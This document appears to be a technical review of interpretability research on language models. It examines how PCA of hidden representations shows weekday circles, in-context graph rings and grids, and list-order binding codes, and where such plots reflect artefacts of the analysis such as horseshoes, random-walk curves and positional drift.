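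The models also use the circle for at least one task. Engels and colleagues gave them 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then moved the vector at the word *Monday* to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as random guessing among the seven days would.

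Ordinary text does little to rearrange the days in the circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, collected about 50,000 excerpts of 16 tokens from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and recorded the final hidden representation in Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors for the same day were widely scattered in the circle's plane, typically lying 0.65 of the circle's radius from their centre. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average vector of the seven versions. This reduced the typical distance to 0.23 of the radius. The preceding words had therefore mostly shifted all seven days together, and PCA removes such a shift when it centres the class means.

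Engels and colleagues reported that a phrase like *very late on Monday* moves the vector towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this, but the shift was at most 6.3° for clock times, while adjacent days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of about the same size. None of these texts contradicts the calendar, so they don't test how stable the circle is when the context gives the days a new order.

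Karkada and colleagues trace such circles to how often words occur near each other, and one of their experiments suggests why the circles are so stable. They deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and word embeddings computed from the remaining statistics still put the months in a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, such as *ski* and *beach*, and how often each month occurs near these words can determine its place in the circle, even if the months never occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues tested months and years but not weekdays. If weekdays behave the same way, their order depends on a large part of the vocabulary.

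### A reordered week

Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days of the week, placed them on a new ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it. At layer 21, the days still formed a circle in calendar order in PC1 and PC2. Lines drawn between neighbours on the new ring crossed this circle and formed a star, but in PC3 and PC4 the same lines formed a ring.

The predictions changed more than the leading components did. At first the model predicted calendar neighbours, such as *Tuesday* after *Monday*. The probability of these words fell quickly, then slowly, and with more context the model came to predict neighbours on the new ring instead. The two components with the most variance therefore still showed an order that the model had largely stopped using to make predictions. PCA ranks directions only by variance, so a leading component can have little effect on the output while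 a lower-ranked one determines it.

Park and colleagues have described this result in two ways. In their earlier workshop abstract, they wrote that examples in the context can override what the model learned in training by building a representation in other dimensions. In the full paper, they wrote that the new structure is present but can't dominate the old one. The abstract's description fits the predictions better, while the full paper's fits the variance better.

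### Overtones of the calendar

The calendar order of the days could by itself produce a ring in PC3 and PC4, so these components may not be a product of the context. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the principal components of the seven days would be three pairs of waves, with one, two and three cycles per week, in order of decreasing variance.

With two cycles per week, each day is 102.9° further around the circle than the day before. Sorting the days by angle gives *Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday*. The days are evenly spaced, and neighbours are always three days apart in the calendar. With three cycles per week, the order is *Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday*, and neighbours are two days apart.

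So if the vectors for the days follow the calendar's symmetry, PC3 and PC4 should show the ring with steps of three before the model has read any pairs. An experimenter who happened to choose that ring would find it in the same components where Park and colleagues found theirs.

Whether this applies depends on the order they used, which their text does not give. They write that they permuted the days at random, and according to their figure caption, the new links join non-neighbouring days. Seven days can form 360 rings, 23 of which link no calendar neighbours. One of the 23 has only steps of two, one has only steps of three, and the other 21 mix the two. In seven of the mixed rings, five of the seven links join days three apart, so the calendar's double cycle would already largely match these rings.

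The neighbour-mixing model shows how much the order matters. The table gives the share of variance in each plane, calculated from the formula rather than measured in a model. The calculation assumes that the dot products between days fall slowly and exponentially with calendar distance, the form that Karkada and colleagues found for months. It also assumes that attention heads add the preceding word's vector at half strength and that the text consists of random pairs.

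| Cycles per week | Neighbours in the plot | No context | New ring with steps of two | New ring with steps of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one day apart | 66.4% | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| 2 | three days apart | 20.4% | 13.8% | 34.6% |
| 3 | two days apart | 13.2% | 19.7% | 14.9% |

In both cases the calendar circle stays in PC1 and PC2 and the new ring is in PC3 and PC4, just as Park and colleagues observed. A copying mechanism with no idea of a week or a ring is therefore enough to produce the whole pattern. (The strength matters, though. If the heads copied at full strength, a ring with steps of three would overtake the calendar.)

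A ring with steps of two initially ranks last, so finding it in PC3 and PC4 means that the context has changed the order of the components. A ring with steps of three is in PC3 and PC4 from the beginning. The context strengthens it without changing how the plot looks, so the plot doesn't reveal this effect.

Park and colleagues' second piece of evidence is that the Dirichlet energy of the new ring falls with context in PC3 and PC4, which is hard to explain if the context contributed nothing. But energy also falls when vectors get shorter. If PC3 and PC4 held the new ring from the start, their energy per unit of variance would already be 0.75, the lowest possible value for seven words, and any further drop in energy would have to come from a change of scale. Dividing the energy in these two components by their variance would show whether the arrangement of the words changed or only the scale.

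A direct check would be to give the model the seven days in random order for the same number of tokens and plot PC3 and PC4 at layer 21. This keeps each word's frequency but removes the new ring from the prompt. If the new ring still appeared in the plot, it would have come from the calendar. Park and colleagues do not describe such a comparison.

### A grid and a ring in the same text

Kowalyshyn and colleagues avoided the calendar by using two graphs new to the model, a four-by-four grid and a ring of 16 words. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a text made of 100-token segments, each a walk on one of the graphs, and varied the probability ρ that a segment came from the ring. The graphs had different words in one version of the experiment and shared the same 16 in another.

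Their question was whether the model infers which graphs it is seeing or only copies recent transitions. To answer it, they fitted a model of belief to the accuracy curves, building on earlier work by Bigelow and colleagues. Accuracy on one graph after N tokens is

p(N) = p₀ + (q − p₀) σ(b + γN^(1−α)),

where p₀ is the accuracy before the model has learned the graph, q is the accuracy afterwards, and σ is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability. The number b is the initial log odds that the graph applies, and it is negative if the model starts out sceptical. Evidence accumulates at a rate γ, and α makes each new token count for less than the one before.

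Accuracy is halfway between p₀ and q when the expression inside σ is zero. For example, with b = −6, γ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, this happens at 400 tokens, where 0.3√N = 6. In a mixed text, Kowalyshyn and colleagues replace N with the expected number of tokens from the relevant graph.

The new element is the starting point b. They propose that the model gives less initial weight to more complicated graphs, and write b = b₀ − λC, where C is the number of bits needed to list the edges. Each edge takes four bits, so the grid's 24 edges take 96 bits and the ring's 16 take 64. A positive λ would mean that complexity counts against a graph. They argue that copying heads collect transitions in the same way on any graph, so λ should be close to zero if the model relies on those heads.

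The fitted λ was positive in both versions of the experiment. The ring needed less context than the grid, and the grid's halfway point came later as the share of ring segments grew. A model with separate evidence rates and final accuracies for the two graphs fitted much better than one with shared values, even after a penalty for its three extra parameters. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the language model is sensitive to the structure of the whole graph.

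These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because there are only two graphs. The fit needs one starting value for the grid and one for the ring, and b₀ and λ can reproduce any two values exactly. λ is the difference between them divided by 32, so it will be positive whenever the grid starts lower, whatever the reason. Showing that scepticism grows with complexity would take several more graphs with different numbers of edges.

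Copying can also make the grid slower to learn. Counting both directions, the grid has 48 possible steps and the ring has 32. A model that copies a step only after it has occurred a certain number of times therefore needs 1.5 times as much context on the grid. The two complexities have the same ratio because both are proportional to the number of edges. Mixing alone can explain the later halfway point in mixed texts, since a model that needs 400 tokens of grid has to read about 800 tokens when half of the text comes from the ring. In the fit for graphs that shared their words, b₀ ended up at −15, the lowest value the search allowed, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues warn that this may have biased λ.

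### Why copying can show two separate graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues studied texts with equal shares of grid and ring and the same 16 words in both. They report that after 1,400 tokens, the class means at layer 26 encode both graphs in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that an induction circuit would instead produce a single blended representation.

We can test this argument on a smaller case, with seven words and two rings. The first ring links each word to the next in a fixed order, and the second links words two places apart. Half of the text is a walk on the first ring, and the other half is a walk on the second. The procedure does not represent a ring at any step. It gives the words unrelated starting vectors of equal length, and one round of neighbour mixing then adds to each word's vector the average of the vectors of the words that precede it.

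Averaging over neighbours on the first ring multiplies a wave with k cycles around that ring by cos(2πk/7), and averaging over neighbours on the second ring multiplies it by cos(4πk/7). Mixing therefore multiplies the wave by 1 + ½cos(2πk/7) + ½cos(4πk/7), and the variance is the square of this factor.

| Cycles (k) | Neighbour average, first ring | Neighbour average, second ring | Variance | Share of variance |
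|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 1.44 | 60.7% |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 31.2% |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.19 | 8.1% |

PC1 and PC2 contain the single cycle and show the first ring in its correct order. PC3 and PC4 contain the triple cycle, in which words two places apart are neighbours, so they show the second ring in its correct order. Each vector contains a bit of all four neighbours, but PCA separates the two rings. Copying therefore predicts that, in this case, each ring will appear clearly in its own plane.

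The separation is exact here because both rings have the same waves as eigenvectors. A grid and a ring with randomly placed words don't share their eigenvectors, but their smooth patterns will still be almost perpendicular by chance. In the 15 dimensions left after centring, a random direction has on average only 2/15, or 13%, of its squared length in any given plane. Principal components are also perpendicular by definition, so if one pair shows the grid and another shows the ring, the right angle between them is a result of the method and not a finding about the model.

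It is also unclear how separate the two graphs are in Llama. The published figure shows the grid's edges and then the ring's drawn over the same plots. Kowalyshyn and colleagues do not report an angle between the subspaces, and they list measuring such angles against the graphs' Laplacian eigenvectors as a next step. The result may also depend on the averaging window, because a window shorter than a 100-token segment would often cover only one of the graphs.

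They also expected that copying alone would leave no coherent graph structure in the activations. The toy model in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* contradicts this, since it creates a grid from random vectors by copying.

The one energy measurement they report does not support their description of the geometry as moving together with the accuracy. They divide the Dirichlet energy by the variance, weighting each word by its number of neighbours, so lower values mean better alignment with the graph. For the ring, this normalised energy was 0.785 with a short context and 0.828 ± 0.076 after 1,400 tokens. By this measure, the alignment became slightly worse, or stayed the same if we allow for the spread.

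Both values still indicate some structure. On a 16-word ring, shuffling the word labels would give an average of 16/15, or about 1.07, and a perfect circle would score 0.08. One round of full-strength neighbour mixing gives 0.40, and adding the neighbours' average at about a quarter of full strength gives 0.83. Most of the variation between the class means is unrelated to the ring that Kowalyshyn and colleagues see in PC1 and PC2, though that ring may be clear.

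### Patching one graph into the other

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also used activation patching. They built 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts. In each pair, one prompt was a walk on the grid and the other a walk on the ring, and both ended with the same word. After a chosen layer, they copied the hidden representation at the last position of one prompt (the "clean" one) into the same position of the other (the "corrupt" one).

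The score is the average logit of the clean graph's valid next words minus the average logit of the corrupt graph's. The table below shows the effect of patching on a scale where 0 is the corrupt run's score and 1 is the clean run's. The last column covers only "held-out" words, which are the final word's neighbours on the clean graph whose link to it never occurred in the corrupt prompt.

| Layer | Normalised effect | Logit contrast for held-out words |
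|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.0 |

The held-out figures are raw differences between logits, so they aren't comparable with the first column. A difference of 2.0 makes one word about 7.4 times as probable as another. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take the held-out result as evidence that the model isn't merely replaying local transitions, because these links never appeared in the corrupt prompt.

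The clean prompt did show them, however. If it is a walk on the grid, it crosses each of the 24 edges about 58 times. An induction circuit would have found the words that had followed the final word earlier in the prompt and raised their logits. By layer 30 of 32, the hidden representation could already contain this prediction. Moving the representation into the other run would then transfer the prediction too, and the held-out words would score well even if the model had only copied.

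Gupta and colleagues' weekday experiments support this concern. They moved a weekday's vector around the calendar circle at a constant speed. At layer 2, this changed the predictions in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, the output changed much more smoothly. They infer that changes so late in the model affect the logits with little computation in between. Late patches therefore show what the model is about to predict, but not how it computed that prediction.

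Copying also explains why the effect grows with depth. The patch replaces only the last position, so attention heads in later layers can still attend to the corrupt walk and copy successors from it. Many more layers follow a patch at layer 16 than one at layer 30, which would account for the strongly negative contrast of the held-out words at layer 16. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that local transitions remain important, and conclude that the model both copies and infers structure.

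A stronger test would use links that neither prompt has shown. On a large grid, a walk can pass through two adjacent words many times before it steps from one to the other. A model with a map of the grid should still give that step some probability, because the surrounding links place the two words side by side. Copying single transitions gives no basis for this prediction. The walk can't be too long, since a link that never occurs in thousands of steps probably doesn't exist.

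### Steering with a single vector

Patching uses a different vector for every pair of prompts. For a simpler intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the final hidden representations after 1,000 grid walks and subtracted the average after 1,000 ring walks. They multiplied this difference by a number α and added the result at the last position in new ring prompts. The scores below use the same 0-to-1 scale and are averages over layers 20 to 28 and 500 pairs of prompts.

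| α | Grid minus ring | Random vector | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

The vector moves the predictions towards the grid when α is positive and away from it when α is negative. The random vector of the same length has almost no effect, so the direction matters. The control with shuffled labels is less informative. Shuffling mixes grid and ring walks in both averages, which makes the averages nearly equal, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues do not say that they rescaled the tiny difference to the length of the real vector.

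The size of the effect depends on α. Setting α to 1 adds the actual average difference between the two kinds of walk and recovers less than 9% of the contrast. Recovering the 45% that they emphasise requires a push five times as large. Held-out links were also much harder to influence by steering than by patching. They conclude that the model has a general direction for the type of graph and stores finer information about particular links elsewhere.

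The direction may encode which words the model expects to see most often, rather than the type of graph. A walk on the grid visits the inner words more often than the others, while a walk on the ring visits all words equally often. If each word kept its place in all the prompts, the average vectors would reflect this difference in frequency. Adding the difference between the vectors would make the model favour the inner words, which make up a larger share of the valid answers on the grid than on the ring. The score would then move in the right direction even if the vector contained no information about links, and neither control would reveal this. Replacing the grid with a torus would avoid the problem, because a walk on a torus visits every word equally often.

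## Order of mention: a different in-context ordering read from components

A text can also put words in order without describing a graph. Suppose it begins "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and continues through seven boxes. To answer a later question about Box M, a model has to track which object is in which box. Researchers call this binding an entity (the box) to its attribute (the object). In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt proposed that language models bind a pair by marking both members with the same internal tag. Later work found that the tag is closely related to the order in which the text mentions the pairs, and that PCA can recover this order.

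### A component that follows the list

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used 1,000 texts, each with seven pairs and an unfinished last sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They ran PCA on the hidden representations of the box's letter in that last sentence, using all the texts together. Each point in their plot therefore represents the letter in one text, not a class mean.

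In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, most clearly around layer 8, the boxes line up along PC1 by their place in the list, regardless of their letters. In other layers the places are mixed together. Dai and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3, Qwen1.5, Pythia and a version of Llama fine-tuned on code. They also tried partial least squares (PLS), which finds directions that predict a label the researcher supplies. Its first direction predicted a box's place about as well as PC1 did, although PCA does not use labels.

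They then moved the vector of the first box along PC1 and let the model finish the sentence.

| Objects in order of mention | Answers after 1 to 6 steps |
|---|---|
| coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat | stone, map, map, string, watch, meat |
| letter, boot, fan, crown, guitar, bag, watch | boot, fan, crown, guitar, watch, watch |

In both examples, five of the six answers after k steps are the object k places further down the list. Dai and colleagues explain the misses by noting that each place covers a range of values on PC1, so a step of fixed size can fall short or overshoot. Across six kinds of sentence, the logit of the object k places further down the list was highest after roughly k steps.

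The edit is x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv), where Bx is the vector's coordinates on the leading components, v is the size of a step, β is the number of steps and α is a scaling factor. With the published α of 3, the edit multiplies the existing coordinates by four as well as shifting them. A second edit, which only adds the average difference in coordinates between first-place boxes and boxes in the target place, had a similar effect.

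These experiments cover only the sentence that asks about the box. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes how the model could get the order from the list itself. In this hypothesis, the model tags each word for a character, object or state in a story with its order of appearance. It stores copies of these tags next to the information a question might ask for, where they serve as an address. The question produces matching copies, which attention uses to find the address.

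### Order or token position

The seventh box also appears later in the text than the second, and hidden representations can change with token position for reasons unrelated to binding. Dai and colleagues used three controls to separate a box's place in the list from its token position.

The researchers put opening phrases of different lengths before the list. PC1 correlated strongly with a box's place in the list and hardly at all with the length of the phrase, which rules out PC1 being a count of tokens from the start of the text. But the phrase shifts the list and the question by the same amount, so PC1 could still measure the distance between a box's mention and the question.

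In another control, Dai and colleagues repeated one fixed sentence about a box. They varied the number of repeats so that the second distinct box in one text could fall at the same token position as the third distinct box in another. The boxes still lined up by order of mention.

They also inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah") between the first pair and the second. The model still switched to the second object after one step along PC1. If that step moved a pointer by a fixed number of tokens, the pointer would have landed among the interjections.

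Dai and colleagues tested one set of texts that mentioned the same objects and boxes without saying that any object was in any box. The correlation between an object's value on PC1 and that of the corresponding box fell only slightly. PC1 therefore mainly encodes order of mention, whether or not the text relates the words to each other.

### When the list is long

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to 20 groups and found that position alone often does not determine the answer. They also say that earlier positional accounts of seven-pair lists predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

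The test copies the last token's hidden representation from a source text into a receiving text. In one example, the receiving text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and ends with a question about what Tim loves. The source text ends with a question about Ann, who is mentioned second there and loves pie. The model's answer after the copying depends on what information the copied vector carries.

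| What the model uses from the copied vector | Answer |
|---|---|
| The place of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the source text's answer (pie) | pie |
| None of these | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the first three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. The reflexive one is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?". In *Tim loves tea*, *Tim* comes before *tea*, so its vector can't contain information about *tea*, and the model can't find *Tim* by searching for that information.

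The positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from groups close to the indicated position. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

A fitted mixture of the three mechanisms matched the output of Gemma 2 2B with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical probabilities. A rule that always chose the item at the exact position scored 0.44. This score understates the role of position, because the rule puts all its probability on one item, and even equal probabilities for all 20 items scored 0.50. Approximate position alone explains much of the model's behaviour. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues let the positional signal spread over nearby positions but left out the other two mechanisms, it scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which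 member of the group the question asked for.

PCA showed the same loss of precision. The first and last groups were easy to tell apart in the projections, while those in the middle overlapped. A linear probe confirmed that the overlap grew with the length of the list. Token distance also mattered, and with about 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

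Places at the ends of any line should be easier to identify, because each has a neighbour on only one side. If the places are evenly spaced and the noise has a standard deviation of half a gap, the nearest place is the right one 84% of the time at either end but only 68% of the time elsewhere. The drop to 20% is much steeper, so crowding, extra noise or competition from the other mechanisms must add to it.

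### The same places in new texts

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) tests whether positions in one text correspond to positions in another. Each text lists facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", then asks a question about one person. Zhou takes the hidden representation at the last token of the prompt, in a late-middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B or Llama-3.1-8B.

The hypothesis is that this vector equals c + a_p + noise, where c is specific to the text and a_p, the "fact address", depends only on the fact's position p and is the same in every text. Subtracting the vectors for two questions about the same text cancels c. For questions about the first and second facts, this leaves a_2 − a_1 plus noise. Zhou calls the average of this difference over many texts an ordinal vector.

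In lists of two facts, the difference kept its direction when the names were new (cosines of 0.88 to 0.93). When Zhou reversed the order of the facts but asked about the same people, the direction reversed too (−0.82 to −0.93). A vector that recorded which person the question named would not have reversed. A code for the named person does seem to come first in training, however. In OLMo 2 7B, the cosine for reversed facts was 0.98 after 5 billion tokens of training and −0.61 after 42 billion.

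The binding test in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses only two facts. That is too few to test steering, because a model that stops giving its original answer has only one other to give. Zhou therefore used four facts and added ordinal vectors from other texts.

| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between questions explained by the fact's place | 66% | 29% | 49% |
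| Intended answer after adding the ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Intended answer after inserting the text's own vector for the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Lead of order over absolute token distance (percentage points) | 72.1 | 58.9 | 28.4 |

Random vectors of the same length almost never produced the intended answer. A code based on each person's position in a fixed list of names explained none of the variance.

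The last row comes from texts in which Zhou lengthened some facts or inserted filler, so that order and distance from the question predicted different answers. It also helps rule out random switching as an explanation for Llama's result. If the ordinal vector made the model switch at random to one of the other three facts, the model would give the intended answer up to 33% of the time, not far below 36.2%, but it would not favour the fact predicted by order over the one predicted by distance.

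The order of facts can also differ from the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases, the vector for a question about someone like Carol was closer to the address for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place. Zhou does not test sentence counting as directly. In short paragraphs with unrelated sentences among the facts, vectors from plain lists still gave the intended answer in 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0% of cases for Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Strictly counting sentences would often give the wrong answer here, but it could explain some of these successes.

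Patching supports the claim that the vector indicates where to look. Zhou replaced the whole vector with one from a different text, where the question asked about a fact in another position. The model then gave the fact in that position in the receiving text in 80.9%, 72.0% and 51.3% of cases, and rarely gave the other text's answer. With patches in later layers, the answer increasingly began with the other text's first word. This test distinguishes a pointer from a finished prediction, which late patches between a grid and a ring do not clearly do.

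### How much the relation matters

Zhou repeated the experiment with six relations, including owning an animal, visiting a city and playing an instrument. The ordinal vectors for different relations pointed in similar directions (cosines of 0.79 to 0.96). After an adjustment for length, the vector from lists about eating performed within five percentage points of each relation's own vector. So order of mention organises this space much more than the content of the relation does.

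However, every list in that experiment used a single relation, so anything the relation adds to all the vectors for one text cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. Zhou also tested texts that mixed two people with two relations, and compared the combined effect of changing person and relation with the effect the fact addresses predicted. The average cosine was only 0.38 to 0.47, which is well above the shuffled control (−0.02) but leaves the fact addresses far from a complete account. For facts such as *Alice loves Bob*, the vector also depended on whether the question asked who loves or who is loved.

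In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts that give each entity several attributes, such as the cities where a person was born and now lives. They labelled each attribute with two numbers, the positions of its entity and its relation in the order of introduction. Using PLS, they found a plane in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B in which the attributes form a grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. PLS is fitted to the labels, so a grid is less surprising here than in PCA, but random labels did not give the same fit.

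The relation axis does not just follow token order. Dai and colleagues shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities but kept the first entity's in their original order. Directions fitted to the shuffled texts still predicted the original labels well (R² of about 0.8).

Meaning also had some effect, since attributes with similar relations had similar coordinates. But the similar relations were always next to each other in the text, so order alone could explain this. Better evidence is that the boundary between groups moved when the researchers made the first three relations similar instead of the last three.

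### The list compared with the ring

Zhou's addresses for eight facts form an ordered chain with two ends, unlike a ring, in which the last word leads back to the first. The links get shorter along the chain, and the last is between 0.13 and 0.44 times as long as the first. An ordinal vector reached an address more reliably the further that address was from its nearest neighbour (R² = 0.82), whereas in an ideal ring no position would have this advantage.

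The chain isn't straight, though. In a shorter list with four addresses, the cosines between the vectors joining different pairs of places averaged only 0.18 to 0.38, whereas the vectors would all be parallel if the addresses lay on one line. In 2024, Dai and colleagues could move through the list along a single component, but they read the vector at the box's letter and in an earlier layer.

The ring plots normally show only class means, whereas the order in the 2024 list experiment had to be visible despite the scatter of individual vectors. Zhou finds the addresses by averaging but tests them on individual vectors from texts with new names. Even Gemma's 29% is informative, because it shows how much of the variation the addresses leave out.

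An ordinal vector works with new names, but jackransome found that the grid's leading plane changed almost completely when the same words moved to new places. Many texts therefore share the same directions for places in a list, while the plane of a grid or ring seems specific to one arrangement of words.

The two cases differ most in the evidence that the model uses the structure. Moving a vector along the list makes the model answer with an object the researcher chose in advance. Removing the grid's plane, as jackransome did, only lowers accuracy. The equivalent test for a ring is to move *apple* one place around the loop and check whether the model then predicts the neighbours of the next word.

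## Telling real structure from artefacts of the analysis

PCA often produces smooth curves from data that contain none. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* gives the example of a 1994 book that applied PCA to human genetic data and found periodic patterns. Very different data can also have the same components, as *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows for a single cloud of points, several separate clusters and a drawing of a dinosaur.

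The waves that PCA finds on a ring are one case of a more general result. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Su-Chan Park, 2024) connects the principal components to Fourier waves for any lattice whose statistics are the same at every site.

### Horseshoes

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They defined the distance between two members as roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. They then mapped the members with multidimensional scaling, and each party formed a horseshoe on the map. Multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into coordinates, and it gives the same result as PCA if the distances are straight-line distances.

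To explain the shape, they imagined members evenly spaced along a straight line from 0 to 1. Exact distances would reproduce the line. Diaconis and colleagues instead replaced the squared distance with 1 − exp(−d), where d is the distance along the line. This is close to d for nearby members but grows more slowly for distant ones. For a member at place x, the first two coordinates are then approximately proportional to

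sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)),

with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02. The points form an arch, as in the spectral embedding of a line, although the members differ in only one respect. The sine passes its peak shortly before each end, so the tips of the arch curl inwards, and the first coordinate alone would put the outermost 7% of members at each end slightly out of order.

The order of the members along the curve was real, since it mostly agreed with ratings of how liberal they were, but the second dimension was an artefact.

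Neighbour mixing also produces distances that stop growing after a few steps. For a walk on a ring of ten, one round of full-strength mixing gives squared distances of 1 between neighbours, 2.5 between words two steps apart and 3 between all other pairs. But PC1 and PC2 show a circle, on which words five steps apart look more distant than words three steps apart. *Apple* and *orange*, which are almost opposite in the ring plot of Park and colleagues, might therefore be no further apart in the full space than many other pairs.

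### Random walks

A line can also appear when the data contain only accumulated random changes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that moves by an independent random vector at each step. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the point's coordinate on principal component k at step t of n is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for PC1 and 15% for PC2. The projections of a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these curves.

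The squared lengths of independent steps add up, so the squared distance between two points on a random walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. For a walk with ten points, the first two principal components are exactly the half cycle and full cycle in the spectral embedding of a ten-word line, and they account for 78% of the variance. A close match between a plot and the spectral embedding of a line is therefore weak evidence that a model represents a line.

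A random walk that returns to its starting point forms a circle when plotted on its first two principal components. With ten points, PC1 and PC2 follow one cycle of a cosine and a sine, and together explain 63% of the variance.

In economics, *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that a few principal components can account for nearly all the variation in data that wander over time but have no common factors. A plot of the components' variances and the standard statistical criteria then both suggest a small number of factors. Likewise, a large share of variance in PC1 and PC2 does not by itself show real structure in a language model's representations.

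### One signal that becomes two components

Neuroscientists apply PCA to recordings of many neurons over time. According to Dyer and Kording, Shinn showed in 2023 that PCA produces oscillating components when the signals are smooth or have small shifts in time, even if nothing oscillates.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* derives the effect of shifts. Suppose every neuron has the same bell-shaped response z(t), but neuron i has strength a_i and responds earlier by a small time τ_i. Its activity is then

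y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t),

where z′ is the rate of change of z. Without the shifts, one component would describe all the neurons. With them, PCA finds a second component that follows z′. If the shifts have a standard deviation of half the width of the bell and average zero, the second component has about an eighth of the variance of the first.

Plotting z′ against z gives a closed loop. Both start near zero, then z rises while z′ is positive and falls while z′ is negative, which brings the curve back to where it began. A similar loop could appear in a language model if each dimension of the hidden representation rose and fell around a slightly different position in the text.

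### Drift along the text

These effects matter for graph tracing if part of the hidden representation changes slowly with position, regardless of the words. In a walk, neighbouring words occur at nearby positions, so their class means would contain similar amounts of this drift. The drift could put the words in order even if no attention head copied anything from one word to the next.

This problem is worse when the averaging window is short. A walk on a ring of ten words takes 45 steps on average to visit every word, which is close to the 50-token window that Park and colleagues used. A word's average position within a single window could therefore depend heavily on its place on the ring. If the window covered many trips around the ring, the average positions would be much more alike.

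If every vector drifts in the same straight direction as the text continues, the drift adds only one component, along which the class means differ in proportion to their average positions in the text. A second component requires the drift to change direction, as a random walk does. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied random walks with a pull towards a fixed point and found that a stronger pull spreads the variance more evenly over the components. Drift that fades within a few tokens would therefore do little to create a curve.

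Park and colleagues presented their ring of ten words as random pairs of neighbours, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Each word belongs to two of the ten possible pairs, one with each neighbour. The average positions of two neighbours therefore have a correlation of about 0.5, while those of words further apart are nearly uncorrelated. But the differences in position are small. With ten prompts, a 50-token window contains about 50 occurrences of each word, so the standard deviation of a word's average position is only about two tokens, compared with 6.5 for a single prompt.

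Drift is a greater concern for the 16-word ring of Kowalyshyn and colleagues, who used walks. A walk takes 120 steps on average to visit all 16 words, which is more than the 100 tokens in one of their segments.

An experimenter can remove drift that is the same in all texts by averaging the vectors at each position over many placements of the words, then subtracting that average from every vector at that position. Pairing each prompt with a copy that has the words in the averaging window in reverse order cancels drift along a straight line, because every word then has the same average position across the two prompts. The reversed steps are still valid steps on the graph, except perhaps where the reversed part begins.

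### Searching for a ring

If all cyclic orders are equally likely, the chance that a plot of n words shows exactly the right one is 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1 in 360 for seven words and 1 in 181,440 for ten. Readers often accept a slightly imperfect ring, and allowing two wrong links raises the chance to 1 in 24 for seven words and 1 in 5,040 for ten.

These odds apply to a single plot chosen in advance. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the first four components can be paired in six ways, which gives 192 plots. If the plots were independent, the chance that at least one showed the exact order of seven words would be 41%. For ten words it would be 0.1%, or 3.7% if two wrong links were allowed. Nearby layers have similar vectors, so the real chances are lower, but we can't say by how much without a test.

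The ring of ten fruits and vegetables is therefore very unlikely to be a product of the search alone. That explanation is more plausible for the ring of reordered days of the week, because it has only seven words and appeared in PC3 and PC4.

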